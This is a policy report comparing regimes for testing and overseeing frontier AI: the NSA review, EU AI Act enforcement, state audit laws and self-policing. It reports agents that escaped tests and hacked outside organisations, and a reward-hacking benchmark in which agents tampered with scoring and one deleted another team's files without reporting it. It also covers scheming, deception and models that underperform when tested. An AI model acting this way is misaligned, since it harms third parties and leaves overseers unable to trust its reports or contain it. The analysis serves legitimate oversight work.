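Executive Order 14409 does not mention the centre by name. The director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, is consulted on the design of the new system but is not among the officials whom the NSA's director must consult about the threshold. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, though the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. The centre still writes public guidance. On 24 November it released a draft on measuring how much AI helps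 people carry out tasks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February.

### What an intelligence agency can add

Without access to intelligence, people who design cyber tests rely on known flaws and invented networks. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked has about 20 machines, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately left a way through. NSA staff could model a test on networks that foreign services are trying to enter and their real defences. They could also judge whether a technique that looks new in a model's transcript is one that hostile states already use. If it is, the model has added less to the danger than its score suggests.

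This is a good argument for using the NSA's knowledge, but no public results show how well the agency tests AI systems. A Semafor columnist suspected in August that the government had little to hide yet because the science of testing was so young.

Classifying the benchmark also protects the test, for the same reasons that AISI keeps its most sensitive tasks secret. Even Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is critical of how much the White House withholds, accepts that some of this secrecy may be unavoidable. Private tests can also give a very different picture from public ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on both a public and a private test of software engineering:

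| Test | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 81% | 75% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | 78% | 42% | 44% |

The Chinese models nearly match GPT-5.5 on the public test but fall far behind on PortBench, the private one. Their developers may have trained on the public questions, or PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The second explanation would also fit the results of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model that drops almost as far, from 73% to 41%. Either way, anyone relying on the public test would have greatly underestimated the gap. But a civilian office wrote PortBench and kept it private without classifying it, so the need to protect test content does not settle which agency should run the tests.

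The most practical benefit is early warning. Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased model can exploit a type of controller that many water utilities use. The clearinghouse can confirm the flaw and get a patch to the utilities. Utilities that are trusted partners can also use the model to look for other weaknesses. By the time criminals can use the model, it can do less damage. The Congressional Research Service also sees a chance of earlier detection, though it warns that 30 days may be too short and that some developers may not take part.

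The warning also helps against models the framework does not cover, such as Chinese open models. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for those. Open models trail closed ones; GLM-5.2, for example, is about four months behind in cyber ability. Defenders who learn of a new skill in a closed American model therefore have the review period plus that lag to prepare. That is enough time to patch widely used software, but probably not to replace old equipment in every hospital and power station.

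### One agency as standard-setter and judge

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, makes the most specific objection to this arrangement. The NSA's director can both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide whether a model meets it. No outside expert checks either step, so a mistake in the benchmark could distort the decisions based on it. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model goes to banks, hospitals and then the public without the extra review, and nobody outside knows that it came close to the threshold. If it is too low, reviewers spend their 30 days on harmless models. The federation proposes bringing in outside assessors from government-funded research centres, with cleared officials still making the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for who qualifies as a trusted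 partner, since there are none.

The order provides for consultation, and the August framework reportedly involves officials from several offices. These officials could catch some errors, but they all work for the same administration, and the NSA's director still decides. A month before the federation wrote, a White House official told Axios only that the White House "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on implementation, which does not explain who checks the NSA.

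Defenders of the arrangement could reply that the concentration of authority matters little while participation is voluntary. At worst, they could say, a wrong designation would delay and inconvenience a developer, and the developer can refuse. This argument weakens if participation becomes less voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could turn the system into an informal requirement, and notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further in Fortune (2026), calling the system a "de facto licensing regime". According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. After that, developers may not feel free to decline the government's requests.

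Putting an intelligence agency in charge has other drawbacks. Ropes & Gray points out that foreign developers who hand unreleased models to an American signals intelligence agency may alarm their own governments. The Congressional Research Service adds that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target for spies and criminals.

The order's benchmark covers only cyber ability. A model that could evade its operators' control, speed up AI research or help a novice make a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model on those grounds. The leaked definition in the August framework refers more broadly to "national security risks", but the order gives the NSA no mandate to build tests for risks other than cyber. The case for using secret knowledge is at least as strong for biological weapons, because publishing a realistic test could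 itself be dangerous. At present, though, biological and chemical risks fall to CAISSI, whose evaluations are unclassified.

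## The case for a regulator with legal powers

The British and American systems both leave out any developer that declines to take part. Supporters of a law think voluntary participation is too weak a basis for checking such severe risks. A law would also cover developers that don't want to take part.

Legal powers also matter after a test. AISI leaves the repair of weak safeguards to the developer, whereas a regulator can order the repairs and fine a company that ignores the order. Careful companies benefit too, because their rivals can't save time by skipping the tests. A law also has to be public, unlike the White House framework.

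The EU has gone furthest in giving a regulator legal powers. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. California and New York have passed narrower laws.

### Which models the AI Act covers

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Systemic risk is the risk that the abilities of the most capable models could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights.

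Under *Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to one that does. The law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

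C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data, this gives about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. A company may therefore have to report a large training run before it ends.

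The Commission can override the threshold in either direction. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but must prove this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. The criteria, which appear in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the model's size, its training data, the computing power used to train it, its test results, and how many people and businesses use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons.

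### What their developers must do

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the Act's text from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists four duties. Developers must:

- evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results
- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the models
- report serious incidents, and possible remedies, without undue delay
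- protect the models and the computers that hold them against theft and attack.

These duties are broad, and a company could satisfy their wording with fairly superficial work. The detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk.

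Under that chapter, a company writes a general framework and then follows a set process for each model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it collects evidence on how likely and severe the harm would be, runs evaluations, and compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It then sends a report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Companies choose their own tiers, as they do under the Seoul commitments, but now they have to justify them to a regulator.

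The code also requires companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators. A company is exempt if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exemption is understandable because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could excuse many companies if the shortage lasts.

Deadlines for the first report of a serious incident depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property, or to the environment.

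### What the Commission can do

Most cases will probably start with a request for documents. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making the request.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It doesn't need to suspect a breach if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

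The European Commission can demand much broader access than AISI usually gets. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to a model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators did. This helps keep the test questions secret from the developer.

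When choosing outside experts, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible but may be awkward to apply, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by doing it for those developers.

The Commission can act on what it finds. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, allows it to request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement, it can order interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market.

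Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine developers that break the rules deliberately or through negligence, withhold information, give misleading answers, refuse access to a model or ignore a requested measure.

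The Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine, so it concentrates authority in one body, much as the American arrangement does with the NSA. But a company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, except for confidential material. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's classified threshold has no comparable protection.

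### The AI Office and its first cases

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its new powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support.

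The office can seek scientific advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists by name. They include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and several professional model evaluators. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk. In July 2026 the office announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes his appointment and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel could matter a good deal because employees may be the only people outside management who know that a test went badly.

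The Commission sent the first requests for information within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. Virkkunen said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

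In October the focus moved to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests over the summer and hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. This is useful evidence for the legal approach because the Commission could insist on more than the companies had volunteered.

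Virkkunen said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened them. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the hacks had affected any organisations based in the EU.

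### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

The Commission may have trouble showing that the EU AI Act applies to the two incidents. Both happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that Article 2(8) excludes research done before a model reaches the market. Article 3(63) also leaves models used for research, development or prototyping out of the definition of a general-purpose model until their developer puts them on the market.

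There are good arguments that the duty begins before release. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, and that word would add very little if the duty began only at release. The duty to notify the Commission about a training run that will pass the threshold also makes sense only if some obligations start before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

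One way to reconcile the provisions is to read them as requiring a developer to manage the risks of developing any model it later sells in Europe, while exempting models that stay in the laboratory. If a court accepted this reading, the Commission could examine how a company had tested a commercial model. But a company's most dangerous model would still be exempt if the company never released it, which is an odd result for a law about severe risks.

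Two details could narrow the exemption. It covers work before a model goes on the market, so it might not protect tests on a model that customers in Europe already use. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, including when the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products might meet this test, though the Commission would have to show that the products depended on it.

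Article 2(8) also contains an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which the Act does regulate. This exception does not seem to cover an agent that gets onto the internet, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and these developers had not planned for their agents to attack anyone.

OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The company's lawyers could argue that a fine for that conduct would be retroactive. That argument would be weaker against a fine for an incomplete answer in October.

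### California and New York

American states have passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, which banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

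| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer of a model with systemic risk | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
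| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to test models | Yes | No | No |

California law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require outside evaluation. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York has similar disclosure rules and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

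California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but it defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. An agent that broke into a company's computers and hurt nobody might not qualify, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's code would be more likely to cover such a break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach, unless the research exemption applied.

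The financial pressure is also much weaker. A million dollars is a small sum to a company with revenue above $500 million, so California relies largely on publicity and on companies' reluctance to make false statements in public. If a company promises in its framework to run a particular test and then doesn't, the state's attorney general can use the promise as the basis of a case.

The Trump administration has tried to prevent states from regulating AI in this way. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. Earlier in 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Under SB 53, California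 can let companies meet the law's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least equivalent.

### Expertise, speed and outdated thresholds

Critics of the European approach doubt that the AI Office has enough expertise. Its safety unit has less than half as many people as AISI's technical staff, and they have to supervise dozens of companies as well as judge the science. Most members of the Scientific Panel have other full-time jobs.

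The office can manage with fewer testers than AISI because the law makes developers do most of the testing and explain their results. Its staff can check the evidence, ask for what is missing and hire experts for the hardest cases. That may be enough to catch a careless company, but it's less likely to catch a subtle problem, such as a model that performs worse when it detects a test. Even with full access to the model's parameters, reviewers would need to understand the testing methods at least as well as the people who used them.

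Some evidence already supports the objection about speed. Five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the Commission was still reading replies and had not opened proceedings. In the same five months, AISI had designed and published a new test in response to attacks by its own agents. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to issue preliminary findings, give the company time to respond, and reach a decision, which the company could then challenge in court. By the time the Commission reaches a decision about a model, the developer may have replaced it more than once.

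Supporters can fairly answer that the Commission's other powers can all work sooner than a fine. A company has to answer a request for information long before any judgment, and the Commission can use interim measures in an emergency. But interim measures require preliminary evidence that the company broke the law, so the research exemption could delay them too. Keeping a model off the market would also do little about an agent that is already loose on the internet.

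The threshold of 10²⁵ operations has a different weakness, because training keeps becoming more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years a model that once needed C₀ operations would need

C = C₀ / gᵗ

If g were 3, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. It would be just as capable, but the law would no longer presume that it posed a systemic risk. The opposite error is also possible, because as companies spend more on training, models well behind the frontier pass 10²⁵ and their developers take on duties meant for the leaders.

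The law's drafters expected this. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve and for benchmarks to supplement it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the Act as "easy and quick to adapt". The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and member states then have at least three months to object. But the text in force in late July 2026 still had the original threshold.

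A new number would not settle the deeper question of which models the law is meant to catch. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that systemic risk belongs to the most advanced models at a given time, or those with an equivalent impact. This definition suits risks that nobody has seen before. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better one appears, and efficient training allows more developers to build one. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk if it learns of the model in time, but California has no such power. Its Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them. Until then, a small company with a cheap and dangerous model could avoid the law's main duties.

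## The case for independent assessors under public rules

The EU's AI Office has too few people to test dozens of companies' models itself. Qualified outside bodies could do most of the testing instead. The government would set the standard a model has to meet, approve the assessors and decide what to do about their reports. Supporters think this would work better than relying on developers, who have a stake in the result, or on ministries, which struggle to hire people who understand the newest models. The British government has called for independent checks as one of four guardrails on AI.

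The idea has gone furthest in the United States, where its advocates call the assessors independent verification organisations. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for these organisations, describes a competitive market of licensed expert bodies. Developers could choose to be assessed, and those that passed would get "a trusted signal" for customers and more legal certainty.

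This approach also answers the objection that a law would lock in an outdated test. For example, a legislature could require that a model not help a novice make a pathogen, and let the assessors update the test. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* quotes Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, as saying that verification keeps pace with technology "instead of freezing a single test into law". But whoever writes the test largely decides what the standard means, so the government needs enough expertise of its own to recognize a weak test.

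### From accreditation to decision

Mingyan Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists applies the idea to Executive Order 14409, under which the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and judges whether models meet it. Liu modeled the proposal on FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services. A cloud company that wants federal customers typically hires an accredited assessor, who tests its security against published requirements and writes a report. A government official then decides whether to approve the service.

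In Liu's version, the Defense Department would choose the assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that work for a sponsoring agency over many years. Liu suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience of working with the agencies that carry out the order.

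The centres' agreements with their sponsors limit conflicts of interest by restricting outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. FedRAMP has weaker protection against such conflicts, because the cloud company usually pays its own assessor.

A centre would have to do its work within the order's 30-day review. It would test the model's cyber abilities and could tell the agencies if the benchmark itself seemed wrong. Cleared officials would read its findings and make the final decision.

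Liu accepts that an extra step takes time and money but thinks the centres' existing contracts and facilities keep the cost manageable. Time may be the bigger problem, since FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months. An assessor with 30 days would therefore need its tools ready before the model arrived.

The proposal also does more to separate assessors from developers than from the government. The NSA sponsors one of Liu's four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Its experts could still catch mistakes, but they would be checking the agency that funds them. A civilian sponsor would help, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a centre of this kind for the Commerce Department.

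The comparison with FedRAMP does not extend to the consequences of going without approval. A cloud company loses federal business if it fails to get FedRAMP approval, but a developer can decline the NSA's review and still release its model.

### State laws and a federal draft

American legislators have so far disagreed about whether to require assessments or only to decide who may carry them out:

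| Scheme | Status | Must developers use an assessor? | Rules for assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026 | Yes, every year | Independence, experience and confidentiality |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No general requirement | State designation and a compulsory register |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Passed by legislature, 2026 | No, voluntary pilot | Assessment against state safety standards |
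| Virginia, SB 384 | Signed April 2026 | No | Study only |
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Government licence |

Illinois has the strongest law. It applies to major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper called it the only American AI law to require outside audits. According to the firm, the developer must give the auditor all the material it needs, and the auditor must follow the developer's security rules.

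A yearly audit can establish whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but companies will release many new models between audits. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, lists five released by Google DeepMind and OpenAI between 10 and 18 November 2026. An auditor who came each January would see them only after months of public use.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open a register by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits. The law defines these as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813, which the California State Assembly analysed, also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The difference matters because California's main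 frontier law relies on disclosure, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had published and followed its framework without finding out whether the model was dangerous.

OpenAI supported both California bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. A company that sells in many jurisdictions could indeed have to pay for several overlapping audits.

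The federal draft might avoid that. According to DLA Piper, the proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have large developers hire verification organisations that the federal government would license and oversee. *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?*, by the software company Airia, instead describes the assessors as state-licensed. The difference would matter because states competing for AI companies might approve lenient assessors.

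Other states have moved more cautiously. Fathom explains that Connecticut's pilot is voluntary. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) originally proposed adding rules on verification organisations to the state's code, but the version the governor signed only required a legislative commission to study the idea. Fathom (2026) reports that it passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to none in the other, though lawmakers can support a study much more easily than a legal duty.

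### What outside evaluators already do

Outside evaluators have been testing frontier models for years without a licence. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and reviews of OpenAI's own methods. Reviewing a company's methods costs less than running a new evaluation and can reveal that the company misread its results, but the reviewer depends on what the company recorded.

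METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own. It has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) lists their independent assessment alongside OpenAI's own account. Assessors could usefully do more investigations like this, because a company has obvious reasons to describe its own accidents favorably.

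Apollo Research, based in London, tests for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people too readily. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version. An outside assessor had found a serious problem before release, but Anthropic alone decided whether the later version was good enough. Under public rules, the government would make that decision.

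Some evaluators charge developers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies market rates where practical, so that charitable money doesn't subsidise them. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it offers developers comparisons of snapshots of a model and of sets of safeguards.

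Governments use these evaluators too. In 2025, AISI and Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest, with $171,800 in prizes, in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. They made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). A state institute would struggle to produce so many attacks with its own staff.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

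In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the software that scores it or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was using, and didn't report it.

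The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. A model's score is

S = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₅) / 25

where each r is the share of runs in one scenario in which the agent cheated. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
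| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, one scenario can noticeably change a model's score. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

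The scores also can't be compared directly with the AI Security Institute's study of cheating. The institute counted a model as cheating when it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used another AI model to search the transcripts and treated the results as a minimum, since that model could miss cases. An accreditation scheme could require assessors to use a common definition of cheating.

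A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Gray Swan's attacks on safeguards against biological misuse succeeded on a single attempt 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Astra's safeguards after about 24 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

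For a government, the tracker's most useful feature is that it names the models, which AISI's trends report does not. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private but publishes the results for each model and environment, so buyers can see which agents cheat, and the developers of the worst ones have a reason to improve them.

### Who pays, who is qualified and who controls access

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also earns money from developers. It is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first in the cheating test. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores. An accreditation body would still have to decide whether such ties disqualify an assessor, and Gray Swan currently has no such body to answer to.

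Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when companies pay their own assessors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron had hidden much of its debt and collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms. But companies still pay their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) examines the same "auditee pays" problem for AI and alternatives to it. One option is for a regulator to collect a fee from developers and assign the assessor, so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

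Strict independence rules would be hard to apply now, because few people can test a frontier model well and many of them have worked for developers. If California or Illinois barred everyone with recent ties to the industry, the remaining assessors might lack the skill to find subtle problems, but without any restrictions an audit might add little to the company's own tests. The EU's exemption for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator reflects the same shortage. Government-funded centres could train more people, though they would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

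Access is another difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as something its member companies arrange "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when that is. An evaluator that depends on an invitation may hesitate to publish a harsh result, because the company can decline to invite it again. Testing public versions avoids this problem, but the results come too late to affect the release.

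Limited access also makes the results less accurate, because an assessor may miss abilities that the safeguards hide or overestimate a risk because it can't see how those safeguards work. More access brings some risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time. Illinois has tried to balance these concerns by giving auditors a right to the necessary material and requiring them to follow the developer's security rules. But a developer could use strict security rules to slow an audit, and a private assessor would need the state's help to overcome that.

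## The case for self-policing and existing law

The approaches described so far all rely on someone outside the company to check its models. Some people would instead let developers check their own models and have the courts deal with any harm. They think a new oversight body would slow down useful products and shelter large companies from competition, without making people much safer.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, is the most prominent advocate of this view. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He wanted an antitrust exemption so that rivals could discuss safety, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea. Sacks replied that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", as Constantin reported in *Trump's former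 AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He told the companies to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, or an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel".

A day later, Sacks said in an interview that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). But he also supported standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors had no ties to AI companies, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He mainly objects to requiring officials' approval before a model is released.

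The Trump administration has broadly agreed with him. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* called for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, and the United States has opposed new AI bodies in the G20.

### The arguments against outside review

Developers know their models best because their engineers see the training data, the failed experiments and the versions they never release. Governments struggle to match that knowledge. CAISSI, the American civilian testing centre, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is a good reason for developers to do most of the testing, as they do even under EU law. But a company can know about a danger and still ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns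 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Like supporters of AISI's approach, critics of outside review think the tests are too immature to write into rules. The public might also mistake a pass for proof of safety. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They pointed out that a phishing email can look just like an honest one, so a model asked to write it can't tell whether it is helping a criminal. The argument is weaker for instructions to make a pathogen, which are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Immature tests are also a problem for self-policing, because companies rely on much the same tests to decide whether to release a model.

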